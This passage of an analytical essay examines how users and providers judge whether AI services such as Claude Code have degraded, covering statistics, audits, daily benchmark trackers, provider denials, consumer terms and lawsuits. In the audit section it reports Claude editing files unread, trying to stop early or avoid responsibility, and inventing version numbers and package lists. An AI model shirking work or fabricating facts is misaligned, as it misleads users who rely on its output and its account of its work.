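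Counting successes is better than labeling whole days as good or bad. Suppose the service used to succeed at 80% of a user's tasks, and either still does or now succeeds at only 70%. If the user repeats 200 old tasks and 140 succeed, the chance of degradation rises from 5% to 94%. If 160 succeed, it falls below 0.1%. Few individuals will repeat 200 tasks, but a company that depends on the service could do so automatically.

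Reading a forum is a much quicker way to collect bad results, but complaints can't be counted like results from a series of tests. Someone who reads ten complaints and counts each as an independent bad result will become 98% sure that the service is degraded. But as calculated earlier, a million users of an unchanged service will have enough terrible days to produce hundreds of complaints. The reader would probably have found ten complaints either way, so finding them is almost no evidence that the service is degraded.

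Forum posts also influence one another. Lee and See say that gossip and reputation help shape trust, especially before people have their own experience. A person who reads that a chatbot is "dumb today" may treat an ordinary mistake as another example and post about it. The second post looks like independent support for the first.

Many posts also respond to the same event. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 Reddit posts about AI services from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that opinion often shifted when a company released a model. After DeepSeek released R1, the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. Users praised its engineering but worried about censorship, access and reliability, so a negative post was not necessarily about answer quality.

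Longer-term trends in sentiment are also a poor guide to quality. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, although the company's models became far more capable. The negative share of posts about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, a period that includes the Claude bugs of August 2025.

### Switching products on noise

Users can easily leave a good product because of bad luck. Suppose product A succeeds at 80% of a user's tasks and product B at 75%. After a terrible day with A, the user switches to B. The first day with B has a 92% chance of not being terrible, so the switch will probably seem to have worked.

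If the user switches products after every terrible day, they will spend about 30% of working days on the worse product. Their average success rate will be only slightly lower, at 78.5% instead of 80%, but each switch also takes time and effort. To tell the two products apart reliably, the user would need to try about 1,100 tasks with each.

People form strong impressions of an AI from only a few conversations. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another person, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. When GPT-5 had been right in two of the first four conversations, 55% of participants adopted its fifth answer. When it had been right in all four, 90% did, although the fifth answer was false about half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 45% and 51%.

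If a model is right 75% of the time, 32% of users who ask it four questions will get four right answers, and 21% will get only two. Two colleagues could therefore try the same unchanged model and form very different opinions of it. The experiment measured how much a short record affects trust, but did not test whether people would then switch products.

### Theories that fit every outcome

Suppose a user believes that a company secretly swaps in a weaker model. The user takes a bad answer as proof of the swap, and a good one as proof that the company restored the model after complaints. If the company denies the swap, the user thinks it is hiding something. If it admits a bug, the user thinks it has confessed to part of the truth. Because the user counts every outcome as support for the theory, no evidence can correct it.

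The calculation above shows what is wrong with this. A bad day raises the chance of degradation from 5% to 9.5%, and a day that isn't bad lowers it to 4.2%. Bad days make up 15.75% of all days in the example, so the average is

$$0.1575\times 9.5\%+0.8425\times 4.2\%\approx 5\%$$

If one outcome makes a belief more likely, the opposite outcome has to make it less likely. So a user who becomes more suspicious after both good and bad days is making a mistake, even if the suspicion is right.

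The remedy is to make a prediction that could fail. "They downgrade it whenever they can get away with it" fits any result, so a user could instead predict that "It will get fewer of these 50 questions right on weekday afternoons than on Sunday mornings." This works only if the user writes the prediction down before running the test and accepts the result.

Beliefs about motives are especially hard to correct. Lee and See distinguish trust based on how well a system performs, how it works and what its designers intended, and they note that people infer one of these from another. A user who gets a poor answer can conclude that the company has quantized the model, and then that it is cheating its customers, although each conclusion needs its own evidence.

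Jones and colleagues found that people are poor at judging motives from answers. After the conversations, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that the adviser had been told to mislead them. When the adviser had always been wrong and participants knew it, they rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. Similarly, a user can correctly notice that a service has got worse without being able to tell whether the cause is a bug or a silent downgrade.

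### Dismissing a real fault

People can also be too quick to dismiss complaints as imagination. Someone who had no problems during the Claude bugs of 2025 could honestly report that Claude was working well for them, but would have been wrong to conclude that the people complaining were imagining things.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people judge unchanged models more harshly over time. This is a reason to doubt some complaints, but it can't show that a particular service is unchanged. Being certain that complaints are imaginary is the same problem as being certain of a secret model swap, because in Bayes' formula no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

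The starting probability should also change with the news. The 5% in the example suits an ordinary week. If a company has just confirmed a fault that might affect the user, 50% could be more reasonable, and the same bad day would then raise it to 67%.

Ignoring a real fault also does harm, because more errors go unnoticed. Suppose a user checks one answer in five and catches every error in those. When the service is right 80% of the time, the user misses 16 errors per 100 answers. If accuracy falls to 70% and the user dismisses the reports and keeps checking at the same rate, that rises to 24.

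Users can respond to a possible change in the service before they know whether it has happened. A 9.5% chance of degradation can justify spending a few more minutes checking an important contract, though it is a poor reason to cancel a subscription.

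## How complaints help and hinder the discovery of real faults

In both 2025 and 2026, users noticed that Claude had got worse before Anthropic's own tests detected it. Complaints can therefore reveal faults, but people also complain when the service hasn't changed. Some faults affect too few people, or are too hard to spot, for complaints about them to stand out from the usual ones.

In the earlier example, a million users of an unchanged service posted 330 complaints a day, one for every hundred terrible days. If a fault lowers the success rate from 80% to 70% for 1% of users, then each day about 1,170 more of those 10,000 people have a terrible day, which adds 12 complaints. The daily total rises from 330 to 342, but chance alone typically moves it by 18 in either direction, so a company that only counted complaints would see nothing unusual.

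A fault that affected everyone would be easier to detect if people were always equally likely to complain. If the success rate fell to 77% for all users, complaints would rise from 330 to about 570. But a widely shared post could cause the same increase by raising the share of disappointed users who complain from 1% to 1.7%. Anthropic had this difficulty in both years. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Postmortem* quotes the company's statement that the first reports in 2025 were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback."

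Complaints are much better at revealing faults when they include details. Suppose the 10,000 affected people are the ones who resume old sessions, and complaints mention whether a session was new or resumed. As a group, they would normally post about 3 complaints a day, and the fault would raise that to 15. The 12 extra complaints would be hard to notice in the total but obvious within this group.

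Complaints also depend on what users can see. Everyone notices a frozen screen, but only someone who checks the contract notices a missing clause.

### What people notice once they have a theory

In April 2026, programmers on Hacker News discussed an audit that blamed Claude Code's decline on reduced thinking. In the thread, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, posted by StanAngeloff, one commenter said they had not noticed any changes. But they had just read the audit and recognised one of its symptoms, saying that Claude often corrected itself with phrases like "oh wait".

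The audit may have helped the commenter notice a real symptom. But the comment isn't independent evidence of a decline, because the audit had already described what to look for, and the commenter had no earlier count to compare with.

Others in the thread treated the words "simplest fix" as a warning that Claude was about to write a bad shortcut. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a detailed review of the episode, points out that Claude Code's hidden instructions were to look for the simplest working solution, so Claude might use the phrase no matter how long it had been thinking.

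People's theories about the cause also affect what they leave out of a complaint. Someone convinced that Anthropic has quantized the model may report only that, and not mention returning to the session after a two-hour lunch. An engineer can check whether anyone quantized the model, find that nobody did, and close the report. A description of the symptom, such as "After lunch, Claude forgot why it had left that file alone", would have pointed towards the memory bug, even if the user had added a wrong guess about quantization.

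### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a service's success rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To detect the fall reliably, a tester needs about this many tasks from before it and the same number from after it:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% (the significance level) when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real fall of this size.

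| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed in each period | Time for one person doing ten tasks per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 290 | 6 weeks |
| 75% | 1,090 | 5 months |
| 77% | 2,940 | 14 months |
| 79% | 25,600 | 10 years |

No single user can see a three-percentage-point fall in the success rate during ordinary work. Over a week of fifty tasks, the fall means one and a half fewer successes, while chance alone typically shifts the total by nearly three. But if 300 users each did ten tasks in a day, their 3,000 results would be enough to detect the fall, provided somebody had also recorded the results of a normal day for comparison.

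A tester who knows where to look for a fault needs far fewer tasks to detect it. Suppose a bug cuts the success rate in resumed sessions from 80% to 50%, and these sessions make up a sixth of all work. The overall rate falls to 75%, so a test of ordinary work needs 1,090 tasks in each period, compared with 36 for a test of resumed sessions alone.

Forum posts are poor pooled data because people rarely post about ordinary successes. *Introducing: Code Canary* (Benenson, 2026) describes a public dashboard that asks programmers for a ten-second rating of a coding session and records the tool, the programming language and the type of task. This can capture both good and bad sessions. The ratings are still opinions, though, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people came to judge unchanged models more harshly. A viral complaint could also lower the ratings even if the model had not changed.

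### An audit of 6,852 sessions

The most detailed complaint about Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director whose post helped to start the controversy. Laurenzo filed it on 2 April 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The data came from the programmer Ben Vanik, and the text is also available as benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude, the model under suspicion, wrote the text, but most of the measures are simple counts.

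Vanik's logs ran from 30 January to 1 April and contained 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. The analysis found large changes in how Claude worked:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
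| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Symptoms such as editing a file without reading it are worth taking seriously, because a model that does this is more likely to break something, but they do not directly measure whether the finished code was right.

Laurenzo and Vanik inferred that Anthropic had reduced Claude's thinking and then hidden the reduction. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped saving the text of Claude's reasoning in users' logs. The logs still contained a coded signature for each block of reasoning, so Vanik used the signature's length to estimate the length of the missing text. In the 7,146 blocks that had both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median length of the reasoning fell 67%, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in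 late February.

People exaggerated the claim as it spread. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026), a popular post on X said someone had measured how much "dumber" Claude had become and found that it was 67%. The audit had estimated the length of Claude's reasoning, not its intelligence. On Hacker News, Vanik said the thinking had fallen to about a tenth of its former depth, but the audit's own estimates for March were about a quarter of the early figure, and about a sixth at the lowest hour of the day.

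Several of the audit's most striking numbers are weak:

- A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to such incidents, and the audit does not say that anyone ran it on the older logs.
- Requests to the model rose 80-fold from February to March, and their estimated cost rose from $345 to $42,121. February's figures can hardly be complete, because they show 5,608 prompts from the user but only 1,498 requests, and each prompt normally needs at least one.
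- The early period is small. Its percentages imply about 1,160 edits, against 14,900 in the period from 8 to 23 March, and only about 15 interruptions.
- Vanik went from running one to three sessions at once in February to running five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The work and the supervision both changed.

The audit also examined the belief that Claude is worst during American office hours. From 8 March, estimated thinking was 18% lower outside those hours than during them, the opposite of what the belief predicts. The audit still took the hourly figures as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking by load, because the best hour's median had risen from 2.6 to 8.8 times the worst hour's. But the best hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning, and 6 a.m. had only 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6 again.

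### What Anthropic disputed and what it later confirmed

Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only what users saw, not how much Claude thought. But he also named two changes that could have reduced thinking. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, in which the model adjusted how long it thought on each turn, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. Vanik answered that the problem persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off.

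Three weeks after the audit, Anthropic confirmed in a postmortem that Claude Code had got worse for some users. Two of the three causes, the lower default effort and the memory bug, began within the period the audit covered. In the last nine days of the logs, user interruptions almost doubled to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. The memory bug began two days into those nine days, so it may have contributed.

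The postmortem did not support the theory of rationing by load, and it leaves much of the decline the audit found unexplained. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, before any of the three changes. Possible causes include adaptive thinking and a change in the work being done. The audit's baseline for thinking ended on 8 February, the day before the new model brought in adaptive thinking, according to Cherny, so part of the decline may be a difference between models.

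Laurenzo and Vanik were therefore right that something was wrong, and they correctly suspected that Claude was thinking less by default. Their evidence didn't show that Anthropic had secretly rationed thinking or hidden the text to conceal it.

Another user, Sean Swanson, audited a setting that the logs recorded directly, so his audit needed less guesswork. He analysed nearly 120,000 requests and found that Claude Code had largely switched from storing calculations for an hour to storing them for five minutes. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Jarred Sumner confirmed the change and its date, 6 March, but disputed Swanson's claim that it made Claude Code more expensive. Sumner argued that storing calculations for an hour costs more at first and saves money only if the user returns to them often enough.

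### Daily trackers

Public trackers try to avoid the problems of complaints by testing a coding agent regularly. MarginLab runs 50 programming problems a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark, using Claude Code itself rather than its own harness. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate must reach 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant over a day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over a week's 350, and 2.3 points over four weeks' 1,400.

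Even these figures overstate the tracker's sensitivity, because a real fall exactly as large as the threshold would be detected only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a fall would have to be about 20 points in a day, 7 in a week or 3.3 in four weeks. Anthropic's word limits caused a 3% drop on one of its tests and lasted four days, so a tracker like this would probably have missed them.

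A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark criticised the small sample and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would greatly reduce random error but cost 30 to 60 times as much.

Trackers give false alarms too. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day, will raise one or two alarms a month on an unchanged service. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results as candlestick charts, which traders use for share prices, with 90% confidence intervals. Over 95 days, about nine or ten of these intervals should miss the true pass rate even if it never changes. The candlesticks also draw attention to day-to-day changes, which are mostly noise at these sample sizes.

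Averages over longer periods are more useful. In early 2026, qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar replied that the company had fixed a harness fault that lasted from 26 to 28 January. This confirmed a real fault, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A fault of two or three days would have to cut the pass rate by at least 40 points while it lasted to lower the month's average by four points.

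On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted that MarginLab's tracker showed normal performance. The lower default effort and the memory bug were both still in place, so the tracker may have missed a real decline. The memory bug would not have affected its results unless its sessions were left idle for an hour. Lower effort may have reduced performance on its tasks too little to show up, and if the tracker compared results only with the previous 30 days, its baseline would also have come from after the default was lowered.

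One commenter suggested that Anthropic could recognise the tracker's tests and give them full thinking. That is possible with a public benchmark, but anyone who believes it can dismiss every good result. A group of users could avoid this problem by testing the model on its own private tasks, taken from ordinary work.

### A decline that came from a longer test

On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and its rank from second to tenth. BridgeMind called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The post also claimed a 98% rise in hallucinations, according to *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026).

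The earlier test had 6 tasks and the later one had 30. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, compared the six tasks they had in common and found that Claude's score had slipped only from 87.6% to 85.4%. VentureBeat reports that most of this change came from a single made-up answer, on a task that BridgeMind had not repeated. (It does not explain why Calcraft's figure for the first test differs from BridgeMind's 83.3%.)

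If every task counted equally, Claude must have averaged about 64% on the 24 new tasks to bring the overall score down to 68.3%. The new tasks were harder for it. A fair comparison would have run all 30 tasks on both dates, but by April it was too late to run the new ones on the earlier service.

The claim was probably easier to believe because many people already had good reason to think Claude Code had declined. But by the time the claim spread, Anthropic had restored the higher effort and fixed the memory bug. Bad evidence like this can hurt people with real complaints, because anyone who wants to dismiss them can point to the test that failed.

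### What makes a report usable

When a programmer on Hacker News complained that Claude was rushing its work even at high effort, bcherny asked for the ID of a submitted session to see whether there was a fault or the result was "within variance." Another user posted five session IDs.

After reviewing the transcripts, bcherny wrote that all the requests had used high effort, so the lower default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. bcherny now suspected that adaptive thinking sometimes gave a turn too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off.

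One user said this made a huge difference, but the person who had sent the five transcripts kept getting poor results. Anthropic's later postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so the transcripts did not settle on an explanation. They did rule one out, which hundreds of posts about a "nerfed" model could not do.

In the postmortem, Anthropic credits people who used its feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples" with making it possible to find and fix the faults. Submitting the session also lets engineers read it, which privacy rules often prevented in 2025. A good report also includes details that help engineers to rule out other explanations:

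| What to include | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt and files, with an older answer if there is one | The task was harder, or the service never did it well |
| Several runs in new chats, with the successes counted too | One unlucky answer |
| The model name and the version of the app | A different model, or a fault that an update has already fixed |
| Reasoning effort, connected tools and custom instructions | A setting that the user or the company changed |
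| Whether the session was new or resumed, and how long it was | A fault that occurs only in some sessions |
| The date, time and time zone | A change to the service that came too late to be the cause |

The complaint "Claude has been useless since they cut its thinking" gives an engineer almost nothing to test. A useful complaint would be: "On 2 April, at high effort, Claude edited a file without reading it in 7 of 10 sessions that I had left idle for two hours, but in only 1 of 10 new sessions with the same prompt." If idleness made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The user could add a theory about the cause, as long as they kept it clearly separate from the description of what happened.

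Users have to save evidence before anything goes wrong. Vanik warned on Hacker News that Claude Code deletes session logs by default, after 20 days by his account, and advised people to keep them for a year. By April, users who had not changed the setting no longer had their January logs and had to rely on memory for how Claude had worked then.

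## What providers' denials commit them to

In April 2024, people complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model's files were exactly the same as at launch. He wrote that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the model from a "frozen pristine copy" and ran the same software, and that Anthropic had not changed the temperature (quoted in Willison, 2024).

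This is a strong denial because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If Anthropic had retrained, replaced or quantized Claude 3, even by accident, the statement would have been false. But Clinton was describing files and servers rather than the answers users were complaining about. The statement includes no test results and doesn't mention the hidden instructions in the Claude app.

Clinton also wrote that Anthropic saw no place where "drift could happen." In August 2025, a wrong setting on some of its chips put Thai characters into English answers, which shows that answers can get worse without any change to the model's weights. This happened more than a year after Clinton's statement, so it doesn't show that Clinton was wrong about Claude 3.

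### Small differences in wording

Anthropic published two denials during the bugs of 2025. On 9 September, it wrote on its status page that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". Willison took this as a reply to people who accused the company of saving money at their expense. In its postmortem of 17 September, quoted by Willison, the company wrote instead that it never reduces "model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

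The first sentence covers every motive, but only deliberate acts. The second omits the word "intentionally" but names only three causes. A company that quantized its model around the clock to save money would break the first promise while literally keeping the second. A company whose software automatically cut reasoning effort when servers were full would break the second, but might argue that it had kept the first because nobody intended to make answers worse.

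Press coverage can blur such differences. The Decoder reported the second statement as a claim that Anthropic had never deliberately reduced quality, including at times of high demand. This paraphrase restored the word "deliberately", which Anthropic had left out, and treated the three causes Anthropic named as examples.

Read literally, the second sentence may not have been true of every answer. One of the bugs appeared only at certain batch sizes, so server load may have affected who got a bad answer. Anthropic probably meant the sentence as a description of company policy, and it makes sense when read that way.

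In April 2026, after the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models", and added that its API and "inference layer", roughly the serving system, were unaffected. In the same post, the company said it had lowered the default reasoning effort after its own tests showed that lower effort gave slightly worse results. This is a counterexample to the denial if "models" means Claude as people experience it. If "models" means the weights, the denial is consistent with the change, but Claude Code's users learn little from it, because all three harmful changes were in the harness. The denial hid little, since anyone who read the whole post could see this.

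The sentence is less consistent with what Anthropic did later. By June, the company had deliberately and invisibly limited Claude Fable 5's help with building rival models. Anthropic could reply that it was restricting a use of the model rather than degrading the model, but a researcher who got a poor answer would not have noticed the difference.

The most precise denial came from an OpenAI employee in an online discussion in February 2026. The employee first wrote that quality did not vary with the time of day or load, and that the weights were the same "all day long". A user then asked whether models changed in the months after launch, which the first comment had not covered. The employee's second answer treated OpenAI's products separately:

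- In the API, OpenAI did not change a model's weights or behaviour over time, and did not use quantization or routing to change which weights answered. The employee made exceptions for bugs, tiny rounding differences and aliases that are supposed to move.
- In ChatGPT and Codex, behaviour could change because OpenAI altered the tools, the hidden instructions or the default thinking time, or ran an experiment. The public changelogs did not record every small change. Even so, the employee said, OpenAI was not cutting quality by time of day or intentionally making models worse after launch.

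This answer helps users work out where to look for a change, but they can easily read too much into it. The employee's denial of routing covered only the API. That month, OpenAI was sending some Codex requests to an older model as a cybersecurity safeguard, so a programmer who thought the denial covered Codex would have been wrong. In the same discussion, somebody asked whether OpenAI ever replaced ChatGPT's models with cheaper ones, and another user replied that the employee had already said no. The employee had said something close to that, but the explicit promise about weights after launch applied to the API.

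Sorted by layer, the statements leave different gaps:

| Statement | Weights | Serving system | Harness and effort | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Same as at launch | Same software on every server | Not mentioned | Ruled out for the model file |
| Anthropic, 9 September 2025 | No intentional loss of quality | No intentional loss of quality | Unclear whether "model quality" includes them | Two bugs admitted |
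| Anthropic, 17 September 2025 | No cuts for demand, hour or load | No cuts for demand, hour or load | Unclear whether "model quality" includes them | Three bugs admitted |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No intentional degradation | Unaffected | Three harmful changes admitted | One bug and one misjudged instruction admitted |
| OpenAI on its API, February 2026 | Unchanged | No quantization or routing | Not mentioned | Bugs possible |
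| OpenAI on ChatGPT and Codex, February 2026 | Not intentionally made worse after launch | No cuts by time of day | Can change, sometimes without a public record | One cut in thinking time admitted |

### What "intentionally" leaves open

Almost no company wants its answers to be worse. Even a dishonest host that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one does it to cut costs, and the worse answers are a side effect. If "we never intentionally degrade our models" means only that a company never aims to give bad answers, the statement rules out almost nothing, and even a host committing this fraud could truthfully make it.

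A more useful reading is that the company never makes a change it expects to lower quality. By that standard, Anthropic's lower default effort was an intentional degradation, though small and announced. The other two harmful changes to Claude Code were not intentional degradations.

OpenAI's shorter thinking times are harder to classify. The employee said the company wanted to improve the product because people complained about long waits, and that "Cost was not a goal here." That may well be true, and it addresses the suspicion about money, but it leaves open how much worse the quicker answers were on hard questions.

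Still, providers have good reasons to talk about intent. A customer who accuses a company of secretly swapping models is accusing it of cheating, and a company that hasn't cheated is entitled to say so. Intent also helps predict whether quality will drop again. A bug usually ends when engineers fix it, but a company that cuts quality whenever chips are scarce will do so again at the next shortage.

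Some changes also help most people and hurt a few. A change that speeds up answers helps someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe, even if it hurts a physicist with a difficult derivation. If "degradation" meant any change that made the service worse for somebody, it would cover nearly every update, and no provider could honestly deny degrading its service. The word has to refer to average quality, so it is fair to ask a provider whose tasks went into the average.

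### How a wrong accusation helps the provider

Suppose the paralegal accuses the chatbot's provider of secretly quantizing the model. The provider checks and truthfully denies it, but the denial covers only quantization. The app now passes only the first thirty pages of each contract to the model, so the paralegal is still missing two termination clauses.

A true denial of this kind should reassure people less than it seems to. In the earlier example, a user who had a terrible day gave a secret swap a 7% chance and some other harmful change a 27% chance. If the user fully believes the provider's denial of a swap, the chance of another harmful change becomes

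$$\frac{0.08\times0.15}{0.08\times0.15+0.90\times0.033}\approx 29\%$$

The denial lowers the chance that something has made the service worse only from 34% to 29%. It rules out the least likely explanation, which makes the other harmful changes slightly more likely.

The paralegal would do better to ask, "Has this product become less accurate on long contracts since March, for any reason?" A denial about quantization would not answer that. The provider might truthfully reply that it doesn't know yet, which would at least leave the question open. Anthropic could have said this in early March 2026, when its engineers could not yet distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation.

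Anthropic's denials in September 2025 and April 2026 did not let it avoid the question in this way, because it admitted in the same posts that answers had got worse. Clinton's reply in 2024 is more troubling. It may have been entirely correct, but it shifted the argument to whether Claude 3's file had changed and left open whether its answers had got worse.

Even an honest explanation can come too late to repair trust. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April, the day after Anthropic's second postmortem, that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to the complaints and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. A user who has correctly noticed worse answers is likely to hear "we never intentionally degrade our models" as "you are imagining it", even when the company means only that any decline was unintentional.

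### Resets, credits and refunds

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers. This compensated fairly well for one of the faults, the memory bug, which had probably used up some people's allowances too quickly, but it did less for people who had spent time repairing bad code.

The value of a reset also depends on luck. A $200 monthly plan costs about $46 a week. If the reset covered the weekly limit, a subscriber who had used 80% of that week's allowance got back about $37 worth of use, and one who had used 10% got back less than $5, although the lower effort had lasted almost five weeks. Subscribers who never reached the limit gained nothing, and neither did those who had already left in frustration.

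After the 2025 bugs, a subscriber complained in a Hacker News discussion that Anthropic had offered no credits. The subscriber wrote that a $200 subscription had at times felt less useful than ChatGPT's $20 one. Another user asked whether paying for a service entitled anyone to "zero bugs, ever".

It doesn't, as a third user readily agreed. But the user pointed out that customers can measure most failures of an online service, such as downtime or lost transactions, and hold the company to a numerical standard. Customers can rarely prove that a language model has got worse, the user said, so "There is no accountability yet."

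A fair remedy would depend on who was affected as well as who was to blame. The misrouting in 2025 affected some people much more than others, so a flat credit would have overpaid some and underpaid the rest. Anthropic was able to count the affected Claude Code users, so it presumably had records identifying them and could have compensated them without anyone reading their conversations. Compensation also seems reasonable for accidents, just as a hotel that loses its hot water normally owes its guests something even if nobody was at fault.

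### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's public denials promise much more than its contract with American consumers does. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify the service "at any time without notice" and without liability. Anthropic provides the service "as is", with no warranty of accuracy or reliability, and gives no refunds except where the terms or the law require them. Its total liability is limited to the greater of $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, which is $1,200 for someone on the $200-a-month plan.

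In its terms, Anthropic promises not to change a subscriber's fee during a billing period and to give at least 30 days' notice of an increase. It makes no similar promise about how well the model will work during the month the customer has already paid for.

Another clause makes quality harder to check by barring customers from using the service through a bot or script unless they have an API key or Anthropic explicitly allows it. A subscriber who wanted to send the Claude app the same fifty questions every night would need permission to automate the test or would have to enter them by hand. Running the test through the API would be allowed, but it would miss changes to the app.

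The terms also state that they are the entire agreement between Anthropic and the customer. That makes it hard to argue that a sentence in a blog post, such as "We never reduce model quality", is part of the contract. A false public statement could still make a company liable for misrepresentation, but a true statement about its past conduct does not bind it to behave the same way next year.

Anthropic offers British consumers better terms. In the UK version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which has the same effective date, it promises at least 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that would materially reduce the service's features, availability or functionality. Customers who leave after a material change can get a refund for the unused part of their subscription. The terms also recognise paying customers' legal right to a service "of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose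 and as described".

These rights may not have helped users during the Claude Code episode. Anthropic could argue that lowering the default effort did not materially reduce functionality, because users could raise it again. A provider also can't give 30 days' notice of a bug. The UK terms apply only to people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, and many of those who complained were programmers at work.

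Anthropic has separate *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area and Switzerland. In the EU, the Digital Content Directive of 2019 also limits how companies can change a continuing digital service. If a change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in line with the contract, the company must have a valid reason that the contract allows for, charge nothing extra and tell consumers clearly. If the change harms a consumer's use in more than a minor way, the consumer can normally end the contract within 30 days free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the contract. This exception might well cover a lower default that users can reverse, but it would not cover a hidden cut that they cannot reverse.

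### Two lawsuits over Claude subscriptions

A federal court in California has begun to consider what Anthropic owes subscribers, although the case is about how much they can use the service rather than how good its answers are. Anthropic advertised its two Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. In Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), a subscriber alleges that the plans gave far less than that over a week.

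The figures come from emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it announced weekly limits. It told most Pro users to expect 40–80 hours a week with the model Sonnet 4. Max 5x users were told to expect 140–280 hours, 3.5 times as much as Pro, and Max 20x users 240–480 hours, 6 times as much. Max 20x, the most expensive plan, cost at least ten times as much as Pro for six times the weekly use. Subscribers received only the email for their own plan, so no single customer could make the comparison. Anthropic's site showed people what percentage of their weekly limit they had used, but not how many hours or tokens that was.

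Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports that Anthropic asked the judge to dismiss the case, calling it a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception". Anthropic argued that "5x" and "20x" referred to each five-hour session and were accurate for those sessions.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let the case continue in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of 6 November 2026. Tse reasoned that people who pay by the month could plausibly expect five or twenty times more usage per month. Anthropic pointed to a help page that explained the session limits, but Tse noted that it was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so Tse has not decided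 whether Anthropic misled anyone.

Tse allowed the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation to proceed. Tse dismissed others, including a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits in the middle of billing periods, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint. Kahn's claim under a state consumer law failed for now because Kahn had not shown that the use was personal rather than commercial. As with the UK terms, consumer law may not cover people who use a chatbot for work.

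The case has got this far largely because Anthropic's sales page advertised "20x more usage", a figure customers can compare with what they received. Anthropic's terms contain no such figure for quality, such as a minimum success rate or amount of thinking, so a customer who sued over worse answers would have much less to base a claim on.

*Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that a subscriber, Isabelo Pascual, has filed a proposed class action over the full fees Anthropic charged between 4 March and 6 May 2026. The complaint covers both the faults in Claude Code and the faster use of session limits at peak hours. Pascual acknowledges that Anthropic later reset the limits and then raised them, but argues that nobody got a refund for the earlier period.

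Anthropic says it had resolved the faults by 20 April, so Pascual's case for the last sixteen days of the period depends on the peak-hour limits alone. Tse has already rejected a similar complaint about limits, although that decision doesn't bind other judges. For the faults, Pascual can use Anthropic's postmortem as evidence that the service got worse, without having to prove that anyone intended it. It will be harder to show how much worse it got for each subscriber, because the effect depended on how each person used Claude Code.

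## Which disclosures would correct which beliefs

Information can correct a belief only if its content would differ depending on whether the belief is true, so a provider can publish a great deal without correcting a particular user's belief. For example, a record of outages doesn't help someone who suspects a model swap, and a model's name doesn't explain why the same model gave two different answers.

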